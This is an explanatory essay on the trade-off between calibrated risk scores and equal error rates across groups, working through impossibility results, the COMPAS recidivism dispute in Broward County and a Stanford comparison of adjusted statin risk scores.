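# Calibrated risk scores or parity between groups: why many practitioners leave scores unadjusted, and what it costs

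## Risk scores, calibration and parity between groups

A risk score is a number that estimates a person's probability of an outcome, or ranks people by that probability. Courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, hospitals how likely a patient is to have a heart attack, and banks how likely a borrower is to default. Analysts usually produce a score by fitting a statistical model to past cases with known outcomes. When the stakes are high, a judge, doctor or caseworker usually weighs the score with other information before acting.

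Risk scores raise a question of fairness when groups differ in their base rate, the share of a group in which the outcome occurs. People want a given score to correspond to the same risk for everyone, and they want errors to fall evenly across groups. When base rates differ, a score can rarely do both. This became widely known through a dispute that began in 2016 over COMPAS, a score US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Computer scientists have devised many methods for adjusting scores to equalize errors or decisions across groups. Many of the people who build scores for courts and hospitals advise against these methods. They would make the score as accurate as they can for every group, then leave it unadjusted and let a person decide.

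### The score, the cut-off and the human decision

Someone who wants fairer results can change the score, the cut-off, or the human decision. People who argue about fairness often misunderstand each other because they are thinking of different changes.

Risk scores are usually expected to be calibrated within groups, which means that among people given a score of 20%, about 20% have the outcome in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without this, whoever reads the scores has a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. For example, a score of 20% might correspond to a rate of 15% in one group and 30% in another. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) argue in *On Fairness and Calibration* that judges have a reason to take race into account when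 they interpret scores that are not calibrated by race.

Analysts can fix a badly calibrated score by recalibrating it, which means correcting it so that predicted and observed rates match, often separately for each group. In many US jurisdictions women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason. Recalibration aims to make a score more accurate, whereas a parity adjustment is any change to a model, score or cut-off made to equalize a chosen statistic across groups. An unadjusted score has not been altered to meet a parity target, but it may well have been recalibrated.

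The cut-off is the score at or above which an official takes an action or a tool recommends one. Once there is a cut-off, one can count errors. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who do not have the outcome. The false negative rate is the share not flagged among people who do. Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups. Equal decision rates, also called statistical or demographic parity, mean that the same share of each group is flagged or selected, whatever happens to them later. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that most standard fairness measures are functions of decisions at a cut-off, with calibration by group as the notable exception. Moving a group's cut-off can therefore change its error rates without changing its scores.

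A person makes the final decision and may override the score, which means departing from what the score or its cut-off recommends. A pattern of overrides can make decisions more or less fair than the tool's recommendations. A good score also doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists worked with AI models that were substantially more accurate than they were. The radiologists' diagnoses did not improve on average, because they followed the models' recommendations selectively.

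### A worked example

Suppose a calibrated score takes only two values, 70% and 10%. Two groups have 1,000 members each. In group A, 500 people score 70% and 500 score 10%. In group B, 200 people score 70% and 800 score 10%. An agency flags everyone who scores 70%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 70%, and how many have the outcome | 500, of whom 350 | 200, of whom 140 |
| People at 10%, and how many have the outcome | 500, of whom 50 | 800, of whom 80 |
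| Base rate | 40% | 22% |
| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Share of flagged people who have the outcome | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 25% (150 of 600) | 7.7% (60 of 780) |
| False negative rate | 12.5% (50 of 400) | 36.4% (80 of 220) |

A flag is right seven times in ten in both groups. But among people who will not have the outcome, those in group A are more than three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Among people who will have the outcome, those in group B are nearly three times as likely to be missed. Which group has more reason to complain depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Group A bears most of the needless harm if they are detained, while group B misses most of the needed help if they are treated.

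The error rates differ here because group A has more people at 70%, not because anyone has applied a harsher standard to either group. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. When the distribution of risk differs between groups, accurate scores and a common cut-off will normally produce different error rates.

The agency could equalize the false positive rates by flagging another 150 members of group B, picked at random from those with a score of 10%, which would raise the group's rate to 25%. Of these 150, 135 would not have the outcome. Group B's false negative rate would still be about 30%, and only 44% of its flagged members would have the outcome. Equal decision rates would require flagging 300 of group B's members with a score of 10%, 270 of whom would not have the outcome.

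### Why the rates cannot all match

The pattern in the table follows from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no rule. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome. Write FNR for the false negative rate. The rule correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people. Write PPV, for positive predictive value, for the share of flagged people who have the outcome. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones; at a PPV of 70% that is three wrong for every seven right. Multiply the two to get the number of false positives, then divide by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome, and the false positive rate, FPR, is

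FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A this is 0.667 × 0.429 × 0.875, or 25%. For group B it is 0.282 × 0.429 × 0.636, or 7.7%.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses the identity to show that if two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if prediction is perfect, since with no wrong flags the term 1 − PPV is zero and so are both false positive rates. In all other cases, the conflict applies to any algorithm, and to a judge working without one, because the identity follows from the definitions of the rates.

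Calibration and equal PPV are closely related, but Chouldechova warns that a calibrated score can still have unequal PPV at a given cut-off. The example doesn't show this because only one score value lies above the cut-off. If flagged people in one group mostly scored 90% and those in another mostly scored 55%, flags would be correct more often in the first group, even if the score were perfectly calibrated.

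Chouldechova argues that the imbalance can cause harm. When a flag brings a stiffer penalty, the average difference in punishment between non-reoffenders in the two groups equals the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. With the figures above, if a flag meant 100 extra days in jail, people in group A who would not reoffend would serve an average of 25 extra days, compared with fewer than 8 for those in group B.

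Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cut-off. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores among people who do not. In the example, the groups' averages differ, at 62.5% and 48.2% for people with the outcome and 25% and 14.6% for people without it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Meeting the conditions approximately requires approximately perfect prediction or approximately equal base rates.

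A short argument, close to a geometric one by Pleiss and colleagues, shows why. Among people in a group with a calibrated score of s, a share s will have the outcome, and each of their scores is too low by 1 − s. The remaining share, 1 − s, will not have it, and each of their scores is too high by s. The total shortfall therefore equals the total excess, since both are s(1 − s) per person with that score. Summed over all scores, each total is 150 in group A, spread over 400 people with the outcome and 600 without, and 114 in group B, spread over 220 and 780. The average shortfall and the average excess can both match across the groups only if the ratio of people with the outcome to people without it is the same in each, meaning that base rates are equal, or if all the totals are zero, meaning that prediction is perfect.

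Pleiss and colleagues show that a calibrated score can sometimes satisfy a single error constraint, measured on average scores in this way. They also show that no method of doing so beats picking members of the better-predicted group at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. In the example, the agency would have to give about 64% of group A a flat score of 40% to equalize the average shortfall among people with the outcome. It could not equalize the average score among people without the outcome, because even giving everyone in group B a flat 22% would raise group B's average only to 22%, still below group A's 25%. Pleiss and colleagues ran into the same problem with real COMPAS scores, and suggest that in practice it may be better to choose one goal.

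Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation on how to resolve the conflict between calibration and parity, and their proof that the two are incompatible does not show which to give up.

### Why ordinary training tends towards calibration

A model builder who does nothing about fairness in effect chooses calibration over equal error rates, because ordinary training selects the model with the smallest average prediction error. Suppose a model gives a score of 30% to a set of people of whom 20% have the outcome. Under squared error, the average penalty is 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.3², or 0.17. A score of 20% would reduce it to 0.16. If the inputs distinguish these people from others, and the model is flexible enough to use the distinction, minimising the error will tend to remove the discrepancy, but it puts no comparable pressure on error rates to be equal between groups.

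*The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) compares a model with the best possible score, which uses every input as well as group membership. The model's calibration gap, the average distance between its scores and the observed rates within groups, is at most a constant times the square root of its excess error over that best score. As the excess error shrinks, so does this bound, but the gap in average scores between groups among people with the same outcome stays above a floor set by the difference in base rates and by how unpredictable the outcome is.

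They also tried it on census records of 48,842 people, with a simple logistic regression that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores were close to calibrated by race and by gender, and removing those attributes from the inputs made calibration only slightly worse. More training data narrowed the differences between groups in what a given score meant, but it didn't narrow the gap in average scores.

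According to Liu and colleagues, the tendency depends on three conditions: a sufficiently rich class of models, enough training data, and inputs that roughly predict group membership. The guarantee is weaker for a small group than for a large one, and a group whose risk differs for reasons the inputs do not capture may get no useful guarantee. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) favour ordinary training for medical scores, but in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* they warn that one should not assume the resulting models are well calibrated in practice (quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), so calibration has to be checked.

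Calibration is also easy to achieve with an uninformative score. If 40% of group A and 22% of group B have the predicted outcome, giving everyone their group's rate as a score is perfectly calibrated in each group but useless for telling any two members apart. Corbett-Davies and Goel connect this with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans based on neighborhood. A bank that looked only at the applicant's neighborhood, and ignored income and credit history, could produce calibrated scores and use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants. Calibration therefore guarantees little unless the score also uses the relevant information about each person.

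### The advice to leave scores unadjusted

In its strongest form, the advice is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as the data allow, using group membership where that improves accuracy, and to check calibration in every group. Under this advice, practitioners should set a single cut-off for everyone by weighing the benefits of acting against the harms. They should not adjust the scores or the cut-off to equalize error rates or decision rates between groups. They should then give the score as evidence to the person responsible for the decision, and let that person decide.

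Corbett-Davies and Goel give the general argument. Suppose detaining a defendant does harm c and preventing a crime has benefit b. For a defendant with risk r, the expected gain from detention is rb − c, which is positive only when r exceeds c/b. If the benefit is twice the harm, the right cut-off is 50% for every group. Anyone who changes the cut-off to equalize error rates must treat some low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or some high-risk members of another as low-risk, and may harm both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel instead recommend treating similarly risky people similarly.

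In medicine, Pfohl and colleagues at Stanford recommend calibrating models for each group of patients, then choosing a cut-off that reflects the benefits and harms of treatment. They argue that training for parity typically brings no group a greater net benefit, partly because doctors can no longer read a patient's actual risk from an altered score. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) cites earlier simulations by the clinical statisticians Van Calster and Vickers in which miscalibration was enough to make a risk model clinically harmful. The last part of the advice concerns the human decision, and Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail*, an article on doubts raised by Pfohl, Agata Foryciarz and Nigam Shah about algorithmic repairs, makes the case for keeping humans in the loop.

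The advice depends on conditions, which its more careful advocates state. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the recorded outcome is equally trustworthy in every group and that there is no limit on how many patients can receive treatment. The first assumption fails under label bias, when the recorded outcome differs from the outcome that matters and the mismatch varies by group. Police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offenses, so a score trained on arrests can overstate the risk of black defendants even if it is perfectly calibrated to arrests. The second assumption can fail in lending too, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that when a lender has more qualified borrowers than capital, policymakers might reasonably give priority to certain groups. They also accept that the costs of a decision may differ between groups, which could justify different cut-offs.

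Not everyone accepts the advice, even when its conditions are met. In 2019 Idaho legislators considered, but did not pass, a bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. In a much longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) cite the bill as a sign of how far formal parity measures have spread outside universities, and regard the bill as a mistake. Liu and colleagues, whose theorem might seem to favour the unadjusted score, conclude that group calibration is an appropriate standard only where one already expects unconstrained learning to be fair. Calibration will not reveal an injustice if the best available prediction accurately reflects an unjust difference in circumstances.

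Many modelers may not have considered any of this. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers from high-impact journals, 23 presenting models for cardiovascular disease and 22 for COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric such as equalized odds or demographic parity. Eight built separate models for men and women, but none did so by race or ethnicity. Of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half their participants from a single group.

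The review covers two diseases and leaves out less cited work. A further search in January 2025 found five newer papers that put fairness metrics at the center of their evaluation, including one on a postpartum depression model whose builders first equalized its error rates between White and non-White patients. Still, there is little evidence that medical modelers have considered parity and rejected it on principle. Rountree and colleagues attribute the absence of fairness metrics to a lack of diverse data and uncertainty about which metric to use. They also found that some papers compared accuracy or calibration across groups, but that this was not routine. Most clinical scores are therefore probably unadjusted by default, and often nobody has checked that they are calibrated in each group, which the case for leaving them unadjusted requires.

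## COMPAS in Broward County: equal error rates or equal meaning

COMPAS, the score at the center of the 2016 dispute, is a commercial product that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It draws on criminal records and a questionnaire, and race is not one of its inputs. Broward County, Florida, uses it mainly to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the score was biased against black defendants. It opens with two petty thefts. An 18-year-old black woman with some juvenile misdemeanors on her record, who took a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, scored 8. A 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery shoplifted $86 worth of tools and scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse. Any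 imperfect score will produce such pairs, including some with the races reversed, so the charge of bias depends on how often each kind of error occurs in each group.

### What ProPublica counted

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained Broward County's scores from 2013 and 2014, kept those given before trial, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. It counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as a flag.

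| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Share of flagged people rearrested | 63% | 59% |
| Share of unflagged people rearrested | 35% | 29% |

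Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have received a low score. When only scores of 8 to 10 counted as a flag, Black defendants who did not reoffend were more than three times as likely to have been flagged, with a false positive rate of 16% compared with 5% for white defendants. The separate COMPAS score for violent crime had false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. It was a poor predictor for everyone, since only one in five of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime.

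ProPublica also used a regression to compare defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and later record. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. But the regression left out most of the questionnaire, so it does not show whether race or the omitted answers explain the difference.

### The vendor's reply

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and now operates as Equivant, replied that ProPublica had compared the wrong figures. It argued that the right test was whether a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, three outside researchers, defended COMPAS on similar grounds in a 2016 rejoinder.

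ProPublica's own counts largely support them. Among flagged defendants, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Those figures combine many scores, but Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, checked the same data score by score. COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities, so calibration here means only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. The paper found that this was roughly true. Among defendants with a score of 7, police rearrested 60% of the white defendants and 61% of the black defendants.

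Both sides had their figures right, but they divided the same mistakes by different totals. ProPublica divided the 805 black defendants who were mistakenly flagged by the 1,795 who were not rearrested, and got 45%. Northpointe's measure divides them by the 2,174 who were flagged, which gives 37%. The 349 white defendants who were mistakenly flagged were 23% of the white defendants who were not rearrested and 41% of those who were flagged.

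The false positive rate for black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and Chouldechova's identity splits that ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which contributes a factor of 1.38. Flags on black defendants were correct slightly more often, which reduces the ratio by a factor of 0.85.

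Northpointe's defense, that a given score means the same risk in each group, holds for race but not for sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that in Broward County, women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it. By the company's own standard, the score the county used was unfair to women, and recalibration would have been the remedy.

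### One cut-off for everyone

Even when risk scores are calibrated by race, a judge still has to decide whom to detain. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the same cost-benefit reasoning as Corbett-Davies and Goel and conclude that a court should detain everyone whose risk exceeds a threshold c, regardless of race. The threshold is the cost of a detention relative to the benefit of preventing a violent crime.

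Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that if a legislature insists on parity, the best rule is still a cut-off on risk, but normally a different cut-off for each group. For example, a court that must detain the same share of each group does best by detaining the riskiest members of each.

When false positive rates must be equal across groups, the best rule is still a cut-off on risk within each group. Imagine a rule that detains four members of a group who have a 10% risk and releases nine who have a 60% risk. On average, 3.6 of the four would commit no violent crime if released, and the same is true of 3.6 of the nine. Detaining the nine and releasing the four therefore leaves the group's false positive rate unchanged, but prevents 5.4 violent crimes on average instead of 0.4. Some swap of this kind will improve any rule that releases riskier people while detaining safer ones in the same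 group, until the rule becomes a cut-off.

A court enforcing either kind of parity might release a black defendant and detain a white defendant with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that this would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that US courts apply under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

The proof applies to the best estimate of risk that the available information allows, and a calibrated score can be much less accurate than that. It also assumes that detention does the same amount of harm whoever is detained. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that jailing the sole caretaker of young children probably does more harm than jailing someone without children, and that a judge might reasonably take this into account.

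### What parity would have cost

To estimate the loss, Corbett-Davies and colleagues took 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and built their own model to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They left race out, and found that adding it did not improve the predictions. They required every rule to detain 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high, and compared rules that met each form of parity with a rule that used a single cut-off for everyone.

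| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" here means anyone the single cut-off would have released, so some of these people may have been just below it. Among 1,000 defendants, equal detention rates would jail 51 such people and release 51 riskier ones instead. The 9% increase is relative to a fairly small number. In a slightly larger sample from the same data, ProPublica counted 652 violent reoffenders among 4,020 people, or 16%. At that rate, equal detention rates would add fewer than 15 violent reoffenders per 1,000 defendants over two years, and equal false positive rates would add fewer than 12.

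The single cut-off also has a drawback, because it detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who would not later be arrested for violence, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

These are estimates from one county, published without margins of error. Two years is also much longer than most people wait in jail for a trial, so pretrial detention could not have prevented many of the crimes counted. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because it follows from the proof whenever the groups' best cut-offs under parity differ.

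Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate those cut-offs. If society would accept four detentions to prevent one violent crime, the single cut-off is 25%. Equal false positive rates in Broward County would then require a cut-off of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (Their text assigns the figures to the opposite groups, but that contradicts their conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a standard.) They argue that both groups could be worse off. Low-risk white defendants would go to jail, and many of the additional victims of violence would come from black communities, since most victims know their attacker.

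That conclusion depends on 25% being the right cut-off for both groups. If a needless detention does more damage in black communities, a higher cut-off for black defendants might be justified despite the additional crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also mention ways to reduce needless detention without separate standards. A court could raise the cut-off for everyone, collect better information, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

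### Why the false positive rate misleads

A court's harshness toward a group is shown by its cut-off, the level of risk it tolerates before it detains someone. The false positive rate is a poor measure of this because it is calculated over everyone in the group who does not reoffend, including people so far from the cut-off that any sensible rule would treat them the same way. This problem, infra-marginality, also appeared in the worked example. It troubled economists long before COMPAS, when they tried to detect discrimination by police and other human decision makers.

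Error rates can differ between groups even when base rates are equal. Take two groups in which 20% of people reoffend, and detain everyone whose risk is above 25%. In one group everybody has a risk of 20%, so the court detains nobody and the false positive rate is zero. In the other, half the people have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 35%. The court detains the higher-risk half, which includes 41% of the group's members who would not have reoffended. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show the same effect in simulated populations with equal average risk. The impossibility results apply only when base rates differ, but a single cut-off will usually produce unequal error rates even when base rates are equal.

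A group's false positive rate can also fall while its situation gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start pursuing minor drug offenses, mostly against black people who pose little risk of violence and whom judges then release. Suppose this had added 1,000 black defendants with low scores to ProPublica's data, 900 of whom were not arrested again. The black false positive rate would have fallen from 45% to 30% (805 of 2,695). The 805 would have been no better off, and 1,000 more people would have had an arrest on their record.

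Some computer scientists, including Moritz Hardt and his colleagues, hoped that requiring equal error rates would push developers to gather better information about the group with the higher rate. In Broward County, the information was already about equally good for both groups. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUC for predictions of violence was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants.

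Corbett-Davies and Goel found that a developer could instead equalize false positive rates by making the predictions worse. They merged high-risk and low-risk black defendants into larger and larger blocks and gave everyone in a block its average risk. With the cut-off held at 25%, the false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, at which point who was detained depended largely on chance rather than risk.

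### Are unequal false positive rates unfair?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that it is not unfair in itself that harmless black defendants go to jail more often than harmless white ones. His main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a class by the same rubric. In both sections, 80% of the Bs are correct and the other 20% should have been As. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A, and the teacher gives 10 Bs, 2 of them wrongly. In Section 2, 10 papers deserve an A, and the teacher gives 20 Bs, 4 of them wrongly. So 10% of the papers that deserved an A in Section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in Section 2.

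One of the four, whom Long calls Filbert, complains that the grading was unfair to Section 2. Long accepts that Filbert got the wrong grade but sees no reason for him to wish he had been in Section 1, where the same rubric would have applied. Long argues that people can complain of unfair treatment as members of a group only if the difference between groups gives someone a reason to prefer the other group.

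Long also points out that requiring equal false positive rates can work badly in other settings. Suppose officials used COMPAS to give cash grants to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalizing the rates would mean setting a higher bar for black applicants, who would lose grants that equally risky white applicants received. The requirement favors the disadvantaged group in Broward's courts only because the group with the higher base rate is also the one that detention harms.

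According to Long, the feeling that harmless people should all run the same risk of jail comes from a different kind of case, in which officials know exactly who is harmless but still have to exclude some of them. An equal lottery would then be the fair way to choose. Judges don't know who is harmless, so they can give equal treatment only to people who look equally risky.

I find no good answer to the cash-grant case, but Filbert's is less clear.

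Filbert could switch sections and hand in the same paper, but a black defendant could not switch groups with everything else unchanged. If he had been white, police might have stopped him less often and his record might be shorter. He may well have reason to prefer the other group, but because of how he came by his record, not because of the false positive rate. The example also doesn't explain why deserving papers in Section 2 looked like B papers so much more often. If the rubric led graders to mark down a style of writing that Section 2's tutor had taught, the 40% was a sign of a real fault in the rubric.

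*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) makes the best case for caring about error rates, and it treats them as clues of this kind. Hellman argues that calibration bears on what a judge should believe about a person with a given score. Fairness usually concerns what the judge then does, so the balance between false positives and false negatives matters. In ProPublica's data, there were about three false positives for every two false negatives among black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants.

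Hellman treats such an imbalance as a reason to suspect that the data are biased, as arrest records may be, or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice, without claiming that the imbalance is unfair in itself. Hellman would make the score more accurate rather than adjust it for parity, if necessary by using race to determine which other facts the model counts. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black defendants. Many developers believe that US law forbids this, but Hellman argues that the law is less of a barrier than they assume.

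The imbalance in error rates can arise whether the record is biased or accurate, though, so someone has to examine the record itself. It appears even in the worked example of groups A and B, where the scores are accurate and the cut-off is the same.

Long allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly. When a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, the damage to the community may grow faster than the number jailed. Each needless detention then does more harm in that community, which would justify a higher cut-off for its members. This is a sound argument for different cut-offs, and it fits the reasoning of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, since c is no longer the same for everyone. But the size of the change should then depend on the additional harm, and could be more or less than equal rates would require. ProPublica's finding accurately describes who bears the errors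 and is a good reason to investigate arrests and the harm of detention, but it does not provide a target for adjusting the score.

### Calibrated scores that discriminate

Northpointe's standard also has a serious weakness, the one that redlining exposed. Corbett-Davies and Goel extend the point to any group. A developer can merge the group's low-risk and high-risk members, as in their experiment with the AUC, and the scores will stay calibrated.

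Corbett-Davies and colleagues offer an example in which 20% of both black and white defendants reoffend and a court detains anyone whose score is above 30%. The tool uses prior arrests and other facts to separate black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores those facts for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. Black and white defendants who score 20% reoffend equally often, as calibration requires, yet the court never detains a white defendant. Suppose that in both groups, 400 of every 1,000 defendants have a true risk of 10%, 400 have a risk of 20% and 200 have a risk of 40%. The court then detains the 200 black defendants with a 40% risk and releases the 200 white defendants with the same risk.

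Whether the flat score helps or hurts depends on which side of the cut-off the average falls. If a bank used the same scores to predict default and refused anyone above 15%, it would reject everyone in the group with the flat score, including 400 people whose real risk was 10%.

Scores and outcomes alone are not enough to tell whether someone ignored available information, since a flat 20% could also mean that no better information existed. In the court example, the false positive rates would be a warning sign, at 15% for black defendants and zero for white defendants, which supports Hellman's argument. But discarding information can also make false positive rates equal, as it did with the merged scores that lowered the AUC to 0.57.

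Broad labels such as "low" and "high" can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose that with a common cut-off of 30%, people labeled high-risk reoffend 50% of the time in one group and 45% of the time in another. A developer could lower the first group's cut-off until its rate also fell to 45%. The label would then mean the same in both groups and look fair, but a court that relied on it would detain some people in the first group while releasing equally risky people in the second. The score-by-score comparison is therefore better evidence for COMPAS than the similar accuracy of its high-risk labels.

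Corbett-Davies and colleagues know of no evidence that any organization has degraded a risk score on purpose. But a developer can degrade one through carelessness, by leaving out a fact that matters more in one group than in another. The researchers' own model of violent reoffending had an AUC of 0.75, against 0.73 for COMPAS, so COMPAS left some useful information unused. To find out whether such an omission harms one group, an auditor needs the model's inputs and must check whether other available facts would separate people with the same score.

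## Statin prescribing: what the doctor loses when the score is altered

Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. US doctors rely partly on a risk score when deciding whether to offer them to patients without heart disease. The score estimates the patient's chance of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary disease within ten years. The dispute in Broward County was mostly about whom the score flagged. With statins, doctors and patients also discuss the score itself, and adjusting it to even out the flags between groups can make it wrong.

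### What the cut-offs assume

Under guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, doctors should consider a moderate- or high-intensity statin for patients whose ten-year risk is above 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin above 20%. Between 5% and 7.5%, they may consider treatment in some circumstances. The doctor and patient make the final choice together.

The committee behind the 7.5% cut-off used randomized trials to compare two numbers: how many patients doctors would have to treat for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke, and how many they would have to treat to cause one extra case of diabetes, a side effect of statins. At 7.5% risk the second number was larger, so treatment would prevent more heart attacks and strokes than it caused cases of diabetes. If the committee had set the cut-off where the two numbers were equal, it would have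 been about 2.5% for moderate doses and 6% for high doses. The committee regarded a heart attack as worse than diabetes but never put a figure on how much worse, so the 7.5% cut-off is an expert judgment.

The treatment threshold is a judgment about actual risk. The guidelines assume that statins cut risk by a similar proportion in every group, so people at higher risk gain more. Suppose statins prevent one event in three. Doctors would have to treat 40 patients with a risk of 7.5% to prevent one event, but 75 patients with a risk of 4%. If a score shows 7.5% for patients whose real risk is 4%, a doctor who follows the guidelines will offer them a drug with about half the benefit the committee intended.

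The implied cut-off is the actual event rate among patients whose score is exactly at the official cut-off. In that example, the official cut-off is 7.5% and the implied one is 4%. If implied cut-offs differ between groups, a doctor who applies the same rule to everyone unknowingly holds some patients to a stricter standard. The guidelines' equations already have this problem because they misstate risk by different amounts in different groups. Some researchers have proposed recalibrating them, and others equalizing their error rates.

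### Three versions of one score

In 2022 a team at Stanford University published a comparison of the two remedies. The team used records of 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six long-running heart studies, divided into four groups: Black women, Black men, non-Black women and non-Black men. It first trained an ordinary model on cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking, diabetes, age, body mass index, sex and race. It made a second version by fitting a separate correction curve to the first model's scores in each group, and a third by retraining the model with a penalty for differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates at the two cut-offs.

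| | Unconstrained | Recalibrated by group | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk when the score shows 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Actual risk when the score shows 20% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| Spread between groups in calibration error at 20% | 1.6 points | 3.8 points | 3.9 points |

The spread is the standard deviation of the four groups' figures. The equalized-odds model reduced the spread in false positive rates at the 7.5% cut-off from 9.4 percentage points to 5.4. Its AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people, was 0.822, against 0.827 for the unconstrained model. On those two results alone, parity appears to have done almost no harm.

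Altering the score worsened its calibration. The model's calibration errors at the two cut-offs were +0.033 and −0.236, so a displayed risk of 7.5% corresponded to an actual risk of about 4.2%, and a displayed 20% to about 44%. A patient with a 40% risk would probably have appeared in the intermediate band.

A doctor who treats everyone above a risk of t accepts, at the margin, (1 − t)/t treatments of people who would have stayed well for each treatment of someone who would not. This ratio is about 12 at a cut-off of 7.5% and about 23 at the implied 4.2%. It is 4 at 20% and only 1.3 at 44%. Doctors who trusted the display would therefore, without anyone having decided it, be too eager to start treatment at the low end and too slow to intensify it at the high end.

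These figures come from a test sample of 2,562 people, few of them at high risk. The actual risk behind a displayed 20% could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 54%. The team tried four strengths of penalty, and these results are for the only one that narrowed the false positive differences while keeping the false negative differences small at both cut-offs. No doctors took part, so the effect on prescribing is inferred from the scores.

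Most of the distortion at 20% was also common to all four groups, and a single correction curve would remove much of it. But the more equal error rates would then occur at cut-offs of about 4% and 44%, which no doctor following the guidelines would use.

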